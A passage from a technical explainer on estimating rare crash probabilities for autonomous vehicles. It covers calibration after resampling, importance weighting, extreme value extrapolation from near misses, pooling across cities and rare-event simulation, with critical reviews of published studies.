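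Undersampling harmed calibration by far the most. Averaged over the datasets, it raised the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186 but lowered ROC-AUC only from 0.850 to 0.839. The F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier finds the rare class, improved, so a developer who looked only at the usual measures would have missed the harm.

However, Liu measured the undersampled models' raw outputs without applying the prior correction, so a large error was to be expected. Liu attributes the error of 0.395 on the yeast data mainly to the small training set, since undersampling left only about 50 examples. As a control, Liu trained a model on a random balanced sample of the same size and found an almost identical error of 0.397. But the control set was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of the altered base rate. A model that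 cannot tell the classes apart outputs about 0.5 when trained on balanced data. The true frequency in the yeast data is 0.014, so the altered base rate alone could produce an error of nearly 0.49.

Class weights barely affected calibration, and Liu recommends them when the goal is a calibrated probability. By the equation above, a weight of 70 should multiply the odds by 70. It did not, probably because, at least in the random forests, the trees keep splitting the training data until each final group contains only one class, and reweighting such a group changes nothing. Liu's advice may not carry over to neural networks, because weights can still shift the odds predicted by a network that has not memorized its training data.

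Liu also tried the prior correction on gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, but it raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096, and the error on the income data from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that the formula corrects only for a change in the number of rare cases, while SMOTE also changes what they look like. In driving data, a synthetic point halfway between two recorded hazards may describe a scene that no car could encounter. Fitting a recalibration function to held-out data instead reduced the error to 0.026.

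The most unbalanced dataset in the study had 70 common cases for each rare one, while the invented log has 100,000. Liu warns that SMOTE may do more harm at ratios in the hundreds or thousands.

### Why random forests defeat the formula

With some tree models, the correction fails even after plain undersampling. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) forecast wildfires in a region of Alberta divided into 10 km by 10 km squares. Each training example covered one square on one day, and people had started a fire in 0.06% of the examples. The researchers trained random forests with various settings on data that kept different shares of the fire-free examples, then applied the correction and added up the predicted probabilities for 2012 to 2016.

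Even after the correction, the highest forecast of the number of fires was over 40% above the lowest. If the correction had worked, every version would have forecast about the same number. When the researchers kept only 1 in 1,000 fire-free examples, the same share as in the invented log, some forecasts were more than twice the number of fires that occurred.

Part of the explanation is that the formula magnifies small differences between outputs near 1. In a simulation with $b=0.03$, the highest output was 0.952 for a forest that considered two variables at each split and 0.984 for one that considered all ten. The correction turns these into 0.37 and 0.65. The two forests' average outputs were virtually the same before correction but differed by 4.9% afterwards. Single trees also overpredicted the rare class by up to 23% in the simulations, although on the real data the bias was not always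 in that direction. Phelps and colleagues advise against using the formula with tree-based models and favour recalibration methods that can learn a model's errors from data.

### Triggers that depend on the scene

The derivation assumed that the developer chose at random which ordinary scenes to keep. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues state the exact condition, which is that an example's chance of entering the training set may depend on its label but on nothing else about it.

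King and Zeng show how easily selection can bias a model, using the example of a medical study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients also sought care and found the right specialist, and a model would not separate these differences from having cancer. Upload triggers cause the same problem. A car that uploads scenes with hard braking will send more scenes from dense traffic or bad visibility, whether or not a hazard follows.

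Suppose the fleet again uploads all 100 hazards and 10,000 ordinary scenes, but the trigger fires more often at night. The fleet uploads 4,000 of the 8 million ordinary daytime scenes and 6,000 of the 2 million ordinary night scenes. The training set then has 40 hazards and 4,000 ordinary scenes from daytime, and 60 hazards and 6,000 ordinary scenes from night. The ratio is 1 to 100 in both cases, so the model learns that night is no riskier than day.

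| Scenes | Share of ordinary scenes kept | Corrected with $b=0.001$ | Corrected with its own $b$ | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0005 | 10 per million | 5 per million | 5 per million |
| Night | 0.003 | 10 per million | 30 per million | 30 per million |

As with the national figure for unreported crashes, a single correction gets the total right and both conditions wrong. The remedy is to give each scene its own $b$, which requires the developer to know how likely the system was to keep a scene of that kind. (If the trigger misses some hazards as well, $b$ becomes the share of ordinary scenes kept divided by the share of hazards kept.)

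Few people could calculate that probability for a trigger with several interacting rules. It is simpler to have each car also upload a small random sample of its driving, regardless of the triggers. Comparing that sample with the triggered scenes shows which conditions the triggers over-represent. Without the random sample, the training data may contain no calm scenes at all, and the developer would have no way to calculate how many there should have been.

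### When the mix of conditions changes

Even a random sample of past driving may not match future driving. The invented log is 80% day and 20% night. If the company plans a service that runs half its hours at night, the base rate will be higher than in the log, even if no road becomes more dangerous.

The usual correction gives each example an importance weight, the frequency of its condition in the new driving divided by its frequency in the data:

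$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

Here a day scene gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and a night scene gets $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The 100 hazards then count as $40\times0.625+60\times2.5=175$, so the expected base rate rises from 10 to 17.5 per million. Importance weights can also replace the prior correction. If the developer gives each kept ordinary scene a weight of $1/b$ during training, ordinary scenes regain their original proportion to hazards and the outputs need no conversion.

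Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because it then leans on fewer examples. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, this is the number of examples. For the new service, the 10 million scenes are equivalent to 6.4 million equally weighted ones. The number of hazards limits precision, so it is more informative to apply the formula to the hazards alone. The 100 hazards are equivalent to about 78 equally weighted ones.

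That is a mild change. Suppose instead that only 10,000 scenes in the log, or 0.1%, have snow, and the company wants to operate where snow falls in 10% of scenes. Each snow scene gets a weight of 100 and every other scene about 0.9. If one of the 100 recorded hazards happened in snow, the hazards have an effective sample size of 3.6, and that single event accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. If none happened in snow, the estimated risk of driving in snow is zero.

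If the log contains no snow, there are no snow scenes to reweight, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Raising the weight on rain scenes only improves the estimate for rain. Similarly, in King and Zeng's medical example, the researcher can draw the healthy comparison group from people who took the same cancer test, but the findings then apply only to people like them. A developer without snow data can make claims only about driving without snow.

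Importance weights also assume that each condition is as dangerous in the new driving as in the logged driving. Night driving in a city with many pedestrians on unlit roads may carry a very different risk from night driving in the log, and the label "night" alone does not distinguish the two.

### Bias when nobody has altered the sample

Probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate even from an unaltered random sample. King and Zeng warn that logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, can underestimate them even with thousands of observations. The problem depends on the number of events rather than their share of the sample. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) gives examples in which events make up 2% of cases: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

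A model with no inputs shows the size of the effect. It estimates a single log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, for all scenes. When hazards are rare, this estimate is too low by about $1/(2k)$ on average, where $k$ is the expected number of hazards in the data. The error is a negligible 0.005 with 100 hazards, but roughly 0.25 with two, a realistic number for a condition such as rain at a junction at night.

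King and Zeng correct the model's coefficients for this kind of bias, then allow for the uncertainty that remains. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated log-odds for a scene, the corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{corr}}\approx p+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)p(1-p)V$$

For small probabilities, this multiplies $p$ by about $1+V/2$. When a condition has 100 hazards of its own, $V$ is around 0.01 and $p$ rises by 0.5%. When it has two, $p$ rises by about 25%.

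Another common remedy, which *Estimating Logit Models with Small Samples* describes, adds a term to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fitting procedure maximizes:

$$\log L^*(\beta)=\log L(\beta)+\tfrac12\log|I(\beta)|$$

where $I$ is the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients $\beta$. In the model with no inputs, this amounts to adding half a hazard and half an ordinary scene to the data.

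Both remedies can make calibration worse. A logistic regression with a constant term already predicts exactly as many hazards in total as its training data contain, so a correction that raises every small probability makes the total too high. The extra half hazard makes little difference to a condition with 100 hazards, but it raises a count of two to 2.5, which makes the predicted frequency 25% too high even though the coefficients are closer to the truth on average. A developer who uses these corrections can refit the constant afterwards so that the predicted total matches the data again.

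Neural networks have a more serious problem, because they have enough parameters to memorize the few hazards they see. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why this hurts the rare class most. The paper analyses a linear classifier, which is usually the last layer of a network. When the data have many features, the classifier can often separate its training examples perfectly by pushing the difficult ones to the correct side of the boundary. This uses up limited flexibility that both classes share. Moving the rare class's few examples uses little of that flexibility, so the classifier distorts their scores the most.

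In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% rare cases, the classifier had pushed more than half of the rare cases in this way. New rare cases get no such push, so many of them land on the wrong side. The same pattern appeared in real data, including 6,377 film reviews of which only 2% were negative. That share is close to the share of hazards in the invented log after undersampling, which has 100 hazards among 10,100 scenes.

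Lyu and colleagues also found in simulations that predicted probabilities became more inflated as the rare class became rarer. This does not contradict King and Zeng's underestimates, because Lyu and colleagues measured calibration only after shifting the decision boundary in favour of the rare class, much as a class weight does. We can therefore infer little from their result about an untreated model. The prior correction assumes that a model's outputs match the true frequencies in its training data, and the simulations show that an overfitted model's outputs do not. Lyu and colleagues add that reweighting and resampling usually achieve little once a model can separate its training data perfectly.

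### A collision monitor at two collision frequencies

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of monitor on two datasets with very different base rates. The monitor, RiskMonitor, uses the internal outputs of an end-to-end planner to score the chance that the planned path leads to a collision within three seconds. The figures here are for the better of its two versions, which also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to that path.

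The first dataset comes from NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders dangerous situations from 14 recorded scenes, with another road user stationary ahead, approaching head-on or coming from the side. Running every scenario equally often would have given collisions in 60.5% of the samples. Xiong and colleagues balanced the data by running the mildest scenarios more often, which gave 28,025 samples from 2,439 runs, with collisions in 50.4% of the samples. The second dataset is nuScenes, a collection of recorded real-world drives, where the collision frequency ranged from 7.4% to 8.1% across the four planners they tested.

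With the planner UniAD, the monitor ranked samples about equally well in NeuroNCAP (ROC-AUC 0.87) and on nuScenes (0.90). But at a threshold that catches half of the collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct in NeuroNCAP and only 63% on nuScenes. The base rate accounts for essentially all of this difference, because the monitor raised an alarm on similar shares of harmless samples, which can be calculated from the published figures as 2.7% in NeuroNCAP and 2.6% on nuScenes. If it did equally well on the invented log, where 1 scene in 100,000 is hazardous, it would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for every correct one.

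A collision frequency of 8% is closer to that of real driving than 50% is, but still far too high. Xiong and colleagues compared the planner's path in nuScenes with where other road users actually went while somebody else drove the car. They counted a collision whenever the path came within one metre of a road user, before UniAD's collision-avoidance step had adjusted it. With that step included, and counting only actual overlap, UniAD's collision rate at three seconds is 0.61%. They also had to leave out 1,369 of the 6,019 moments in the UniAD test because the planner was tracking no vehicle, which removed some of the quietest driving. By their definition, the planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, whereas a human driver averaging 30 miles per hour and two collisions per million miles has one about every 17,000 hours.

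The monitor's scores also cannot be read as probabilities, even on these datasets. Xiong and colleagues trained four models, each on all the collisions and a quarter of the other samples, with class weights that made the two groups count equally, and averaged the results. They also used focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right. Unlike log loss, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is 1%, the output that minimizes it is about 15% with their setting and no class weights. They did not test calibration, leaving it to future work.

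The prior correction could not convert the NeuroNCAP scores into road risks either, because it needs harmless samples that represent ordinary driving, and those in NeuroNCAP come from staged emergencies. When an alarm based on the scores made the car brake to a standstill, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. But every scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure the downside of braking unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

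On nuScenes, where false alarms do occur, the monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues give one false alarm per hour as an example of a rate relevant to deployment, but the test recordings last only 50 minutes.

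## Estimating crash risk from near misses and pooled data

Prior corrections and importance weights rescale the hazards in a log, but they cannot supply hazards that never happened. At the human rate of two crashes per million miles, a fleet that has driven 500,000 miles in a new city would have one crash on average, which is far too few to train or test a model. The developer can also learn from near misses, but these are informative only if they are consistently related to crashes. Another option is to pool data from places where the fleet has driven more, which works only if those places are similar to the new city.

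### Choosing a near-miss measure

A near miss is an encounter that came close to a collision by some measure. The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 15 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.5 seconds.

The traditional version works for cars in the same lane, but at junctions paths cross. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, therefore treat each vehicle as a rectangle. They measure the distance $d$ between the two rectangles along the direction of relative motion and divide by the relative speed:

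$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert}$$

If the rectangles would miss each other, the TTC is infinite.

This still assumes that both vehicles travel in straight lines, which is wrong in a turn. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) project each vehicle's path using its current steering angle and acceleration. They also check for predicted contact with kerbs and medians, because a measure that compares only pairs of vehicles cannot detect a car that is about to run off the road.

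Another measure, post-encroachment time (PET), is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Calculating PET doesn't require projecting their motion, but the value is known only after both have passed. It can therefore serve as a training label but not as an input to a real-time model.

Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) both fall to zero at contact, so analysts can estimate crash risk by extrapolating near-miss data to zero. They can't do the same with hard braking, because no particular deceleration amounts to a crash.

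### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

Extreme value theory models the tails of distributions. Engineers use it to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record, and traffic researchers use it to extrapolate from near misses to crashes.

The developer first takes the lowest time to collision (TTC) from each encounter, because the method assumes independent observations and using every frame would count the same near miss many times. The developer then reverses the sign, so that $X=-\text{TTC}$ and larger values are more dangerous. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and a crash is at 0.

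The developer then picks a threshold $u$, say −1.5, and keeps only the encounters beyond it. For each of these, the exceedance $Y=X-u$ measures how far the encounter went past the threshold. If the threshold is extreme enough, the exceedances approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like (within broad mathematical conditions):

$$P(Y\le y)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

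The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape $\xi$ sets how fast the tail thins out. At $\xi=0$ the distribution is exponential. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, while a negative shape means no exceedance can be larger than $-\sigma/\xi$.

After estimating $\sigma$ and $\xi$ by maximum likelihood, the developer can calculate the probability that a near miss reaches contact, which takes an exceedance of $|u|$:

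$$R=\left(1+\frac{\xi|u|}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},\qquad R=e^{-|u|/\sigma}\ \text{ if }\ \xi=0$$

Multiplying $R$ by the number of near misses beyond the threshold gives the expected number of crashes over the same driving.

The threshold must be strict enough to exclude ordinary driving, where the Pareto approximation fails, without leaving too few near misses to fit. Researchers usually plot the average exceedance at each candidate threshold and look for where the plot becomes straight, as it should if the approximation holds. They also check that the estimated shape parameter stops changing. Liu and colleagues used this method to choose a threshold of 1.1 seconds for one simulated hour of traffic.

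Anis and colleagues avoid the threshold by taking the worst moment in each time window and fitting a related distribution, the generalised extreme value distribution, to those moments. The drawback is that a window with several near misses contributes only one.

For a learned risk model, $R$ works as a conversion factor. Near misses are common enough to train on, so the model can predict the probability of a near miss in scene $x$, and then

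$$P(\text{crash}\mid x)=P(\text{near miss}\mid x)\times R(x)$$

If a scene has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near miss and $R$ is 0.0001, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million. $R$ depends on the kind of encounter, so rear-end and crossing conflicts need separate values.

### How much the shape matters

In this example, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the scale is 0.25 seconds, and the 250,000 miles in the invented log contain 2,000 near misses beyond that threshold.

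| Shape | Crash probability per near miss | Expected crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 18 | 73 |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 5 | 20 |
| −0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This fleet's estimated crash rate is ten times that of human drivers if the shape parameter is 0, but less than half the human rate if it is −0.1. At −0.2, exceedances cannot be larger than 1.25 seconds, so TTC cannot fall below 0.25 seconds and a crash is impossible under the model.

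A developer cannot easily tell these shapes apart. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ near misses, or 0.1 for 100 near misses when the shape is near zero. When errors in the scale are also included, a 95% interval around a crash probability of 0.0025 extends by a factor of about 14 in each direction with 100 near misses, and by a factor of 1.8 with 2,000. These intervals also assume that the Pareto distribution holds exactly up to contact.

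That assumption is hard to defend if crashes and near misses have different causes. Most near misses in a log end safely because somebody braked or swerved, so the fitted curve describes how close attentive people come to crashing. Suppose 1 driver in 1,000 is asleep and always crashes. These drivers add 0.001 to the crash probability per near miss, which is ten times the entire estimate at shape −0.1. A sample of 500 near misses would probably include none of them, so the curve would still appear to fit well.

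### Comparisons with recorded crashes

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the morning rush hour five times at each, using a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of driving from 19 countries, and fitted the tail of the distribution of simulated near misses. They compared the results with the 17 police-reported crashes between vehicles at these junctions from 2021 to 2023.

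The researchers fitted a separate curve to each of the five simulated hours and averaged the predictions. The averaged prediction fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate at all five junctions, compared with three when they fitted one curve to the combined hours. The average error was about 0.6 crashes a year with either approach.

The intervals are very wide, so five forecasts out of five falling within them is weaker evidence than it may seem. At a junction with one recorded crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. Forecasting 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. Giving every junction the average recorded rate, 1.13 a year, would have given an average error of 0.61, the same as the separate fits. But choosing those numbers would have required the crash records, and the simulation used none, so getting the right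 order of magnitude is still an achievement.

The fits are unstable at individual junctions. At one, the separate fits gave an average of 1.79 crashes a year, while the combined fit gave 0.01 from the same near misses. At another, the estimated shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulated hours. The combined fit there had a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. These values put the limit at 1.27 seconds, which implies that a crash is impossible, although two had happened there in three years.

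Liu and colleagues also scale their estimate to a year by multiplying by all the hours in it, as if every hour were a weekday rush hour. Their published formula multiplies $R$ by the number of hours but leaves out the number of near misses per hour, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

An older, rule-based traffic simulator gave no usable predictions at all. At four junctions, the estimated shape was below −1, where maximum likelihood estimates are unreliable, and at the fifth the predicted rate was zero. Liu and colleagues ran this simulator with its default settings, while earlier studies that reported success had first tuned it to each junction. (Counting the learned model's own simulated crashes did worse still, with a prediction of 47,304 a year at one junction.)

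Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the threshold problem in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*. They recorded three or four hours of video at each of three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, and measured the post-encroachment time (PET) between successive cars. They then estimated the yearly number of daytime rear-end crashes with several ways of setting the threshold and compared the estimates with insurance records from 2013 to 2015.

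| Way of setting the threshold | 72 Ave & 128 St | 72 Ave & 132 St | Fraser Hwy & 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crashes per year | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| By eye, from diagnostic plots | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| A percentile that varies with traffic | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |
| Joint model, gamma | 13.2 | 2.7 | 130.5 |
| Joint model, normal | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Joint model, lognormal | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

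The joint models describe ordinary encounters with one distribution and extreme ones with a generalised Pareto, and estimate the boundary between them together with the other parameters. The lognormal version's estimates came closest to the recorded crashes. It also scored best on a standard measure of fit that uses no crash data, so a developer could have picked it in advance.

However, a good fit to the near misses did not reliably give a good crash estimate. The gamma version fitted second best but predicted 130.5 crashes a year when 3.3 occurred, while the normal version fitted far worse and predicted 3.7. Even the best model's estimate of 3.5 crashes a year is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38. Yue and colleagues also report inconsistent counts, with 43 crashes and 3,310 conflicts in the text but 25 and 1,920 in the table.

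These studies cover so few sites that they support using near misses only for a rough estimate of crash risk, perhaps to within a factor of ten when the threshold is well chosen. Developers who rely on such an estimate should at least repeat it at several thresholds, because an estimated crash rate that changes a hundredfold with the threshold is not a valid measurement of crash risk.

### Risk scores learned from ordinary driving

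A fixed TTC threshold treats every situation alike, although a gap that is normal in a slow queue may be dangerous on a wet motorway. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, train a neural network to learn which gaps are normal in which circumstances. The training data contain only ordinary driving, with no crash labels. For a context $X$, which includes the road users' speeds and can include weather, lighting and road surface, the network outputs a lognormal distribution of the spacing $S$ between them. The generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) of an observed spacing $s$ is

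$$M=\log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln P(S>s\mid X)}\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the number of encounters in the same context needed for a 50% chance of at least one gap this small. A median gap scores 0, and a gap so small that only 1 in 1,000 is smaller scores 2.8.

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 2,591 events from SHRP2, the study of volunteers' instrumented cars. Of these, 110 were crashes and the rest were near-crashes. They compared it with four older measures based on the road users' current motion. At the threshold where each method detected at least 90% of dangerous events, 81% of GSSM's alarms were correct, against 80% for the best older measure. GSSM's advantage was clearer in its false alarm rate and in conflicts between crossing or turning vehicles, although there were only 93 such conflicts. Its median warning time was 2.6 seconds.

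The choice of test events probably inflated GSSM's measured performance. The SHRP2 data do not identify which nearby road user was the dangerous one, so Jiao and colleagues chose it by a vote among the measures, in which versions of GSSM outnumbered the older measures. They dropped events where the vote gave no clear result, which removed nearly half of the 4,875 candidates and 172 of the 282 crashes.

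GSSM had no advantage over older measures on a different set of recordings, from the 100-Car study. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, measured how well each method avoids false alarms while catching at least 90% of dangerous sequences, where 100% is perfect. GSSM scored 82.8%, and the best of three older measures scored 84.0%. A network they trained on pairs of moments, labelled by which was riskier, scored 97.1%. In some pairs, both moments came from the same conflict and the later one counted as riskier. Other pairs matched a moment from a conflict with one from normal driving. The comparison favours that network because it learned from conflicts in the same study, while GSSM learned only from normal driving.

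Neither score is a crash probability. Li and colleagues point out that how unusual driving is does not always match how dangerous it is. Two cars passing each other slowly in a narrow lane may be unusually close but in little danger. If most drivers on a motorway tailgate, GSSM scores tailgating as normal, even though it is dangerous.

The mathematics of GSSM also gives no crash frequency. A lognormal variable is always greater than zero, so the fitted distribution assigns contact, a gap of zero, a probability of exactly zero in every context. Jiao and colleagues provide a formula that converts a score into the probability that the observed gap is the smallest in a given number of encounters, which is not the probability of a crash. Inserting a scene's own score always gives 0.5.

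The network trained on pairs uses a ranking loss that depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. Li and colleagues fix the scale by pulling the score at the moment of impact towards a chosen value, but this value is also arbitrary. Turning either score into a probability requires recorded outcomes showing how often scenes with a given score end in a crash.

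### Hard braking and dangerous roads

Hard braking is much easier to record than TTC because it can be detected without a view of other road users. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hard braking indicates where crashes happen. The study compared hard-braking events in September 2025, recorded from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car system, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,600 road segments in California and Virginia. There were 18 times as many segments with at least one hard-braking event as segments with a crash.

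Li and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, which models counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. It predicts crashes per mile driven from the logarithm of the braking rate, road type, ramps, curvature and the number of lanes. The coefficient on braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically significant.

If the logarithm is natural, then all else being equal, a road with twice as much hard braking per mile has a crash rate 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. With this many segments, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. A developer who used Virginia's coefficient in California would greatly exaggerate the differences in crash rate between roads.

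The paper's example shows how little the California coefficient for hard braking explains. A short stretch of motorway near San Francisco, where two busy roads merge, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking for the state's motorways. With a coefficient of 0.02, that much hard braking by itself predicts a crash rate only 9% above average. Most of the predicted risk there comes from the ramps, whose coefficient of 1.24 multiplies the predicted crash rate by about 3.5.

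Road segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with a little, because many had too little traffic for any hard braking to show up in a month. The oldest crashes also predate the braking data by ten years, so the comparison can only reflect road features that rarely change.

Hard-braking data may help a developer choose which roads to examine first, but they do not give a crash rate. They are even less suitable for comparing software versions. A new version might brake hard less often because it anticipates danger better, or because it fails to notice the danger.

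### Borrowing from other cities

When a fleet has driven little in one city, its crash rate there is mostly noise, but the fleet average ignores what is different about the city. Credibility weighting, a method that actuaries developed for setting insurance premiums, combines the two. For a city with $k_i$ crashes in $m_i$ million miles, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\lambda_i=Z_i\,\frac{k_i}{m_i}+(1-Z_i)\,\mu,\qquad Z_i=\frac{m_i}{m_i+\mu/\tau^2}$$

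where $\mu$ is the fleet average and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between cities. Chance alone gives the city's own rate a variance of about $\mu/m_i$, so $Z_i$ is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. The formula is equivalent to adding $\mu/\tau^2$ million miles of average driving to each city's record.

In the insurance institute's recount, for example, Waymo averaged 1.28 crashes per million miles. Suppose the true rates in different cities have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $\mu/\tau^2=1.28/0.16=8$ million miles.

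| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight $Z$ | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 0.06 | 1.43 |

Pooling barely changes Phoenix's rate but lowers Austin's from 3.60 to 1.43. It also prevents estimates of zero. If Austin had recorded no crashes, its pooled rate would be 1.20.

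The standard deviation of 0.4 is the weak point because it is an assumption. Four cities are too few to estimate how much cities in general differ. Austin's pooled rate would be 1.32 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 1.78 with 0.8.

A hierarchical model estimates the fleet average, the spread across cities and each city's rate together. It can also replace the fleet average with a prediction based on road type, traffic or weather, so that each place's estimate moves towards those of similar places. Yue and colleagues let the near-miss distribution vary with traffic conditions and gave each junction its own baseline. Anis and colleagues pooled 28 sites along one road in Miami, and their model ranked moments by risk with a ROC-AUC between 0.75 and 0.89. They define crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical value, so their results do not test whether the estimated risk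 matches the frequency of crashes.

Pooling is especially useful for extreme value estimates because the shape parameter is hard to estimate precisely. If 28 sites share the same shape parameter and each has 100 near misses, the standard error of that parameter is about 0.1 using one site's data and about 0.02 using data from all 28.

### When pooling hides a dangerous place

Suppose Waymo entered a fifth city where its true crash rate was 5 per million miles, and had five crashes in the first million. Under the same assumptions, the pooled estimate is $(10.24+5)/(8+1)=1.69$, about a third of the true rate and barely above San Francisco's. On average, the pooled estimate would reach half the true rate only after 3.9 million miles and about 20 crashes.

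The raw count gives a much earlier warning. If the city were as safe as the fleet average, the chance of five or more crashes in a million miles would be about 1 in 100. A developer should therefore check how unlikely each place's count would be at the pooled rate before relying on that rate.

The formula assumes that, before seeing the crash counts, nobody has a reason to think one city is more dangerous than another. This assumption fails when a company expands from four dry cities to a snowy one, and the spread in crash rates among the dry cities doesn't show how much snow changes the risk. Companies also tend to drive least in the conditions their systems handle worst. The data from those conditions then get the smallest weights, so pooling lowers the estimated crash rates that should stay high.

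One remedy is to pool snowy cities only with each other or, if there is only one, to assume that crash rates vary much more between cities. Near misses can also help, because a million miles may contain thousands of them. If they are four times as frequent in the new city as elsewhere, the developer has good reason not to pull the city's estimated crash rate towards the fleet average.

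## Estimating crash risk by simulation

A developer who has little driving data from a new city, or none from new software, can simulate the driving instead. Simulation can estimate the average crash rate if the simulated situations occur in realistic proportions. It can also estimate the risk in one recorded scene if the developer starts many runs from that scene and counts the collisions. The developer can use either estimate to train or check a risk model. The difficulty is that crashes should be as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road.

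### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo sampling. The developer draws a situation $X$ from a base distribution $P_0$, which describes how often each kind of traffic, weather and driver behaviour occurs. The developer then runs the simulation, records whether it ends in a crash, and repeats. If the true probability is $p$, the relative error after $N$ runs is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Np)}$, so an error of $\epsilon$ requires

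$$N\approx\frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million simulation runs. For that accuracy, the developer needs about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are. If each run lasts 10 seconds, 100 million runs amount to 32 years of simulated driving, and the developer would have to repeat them for every new version of the software.

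### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes hazards common in the simulation and then weights them back to their real frequency. The developer draws situations from a different distribution $Q$, chosen to produce more crashes, and estimates

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}]\;\frac{P_0(X_i)}{Q(X_i)}$$

The ratio is the same kind of importance weight used to correct a biased training set, but here the developer creates the bias on purpose and knows its exact size.

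Suppose a car crashes exactly when the vehicle ahead brakes hard while the sun blinds the camera, and each event happens independently in 1 run in 1,000. The crash probability is then one in a million. If the developer makes each event happen independently in half of the runs, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2=0.000004$ and every other run counts as zero, so the average over all runs is still one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 300 runs with this method, instead of 100 million.

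This works so well because the developer knew what causes the crash. For real driving software, the developer needs an algorithm to find the causes. One such algorithm, the cross-entropy method, first runs a batch of simulations drawn from the base distribution. It then shifts $Q$ towards the most dangerous few percent and runs another batch from $Q$, repeating until crashes or near-crashes are common.

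O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied this method to complete driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images. The system under test drove one of six simulated vehicles on a 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in videos of real traffic drove the other five. The algorithm could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the driver model. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold.

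The table shows their estimates for a system that used laser sensors instead of a camera, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| TTC threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
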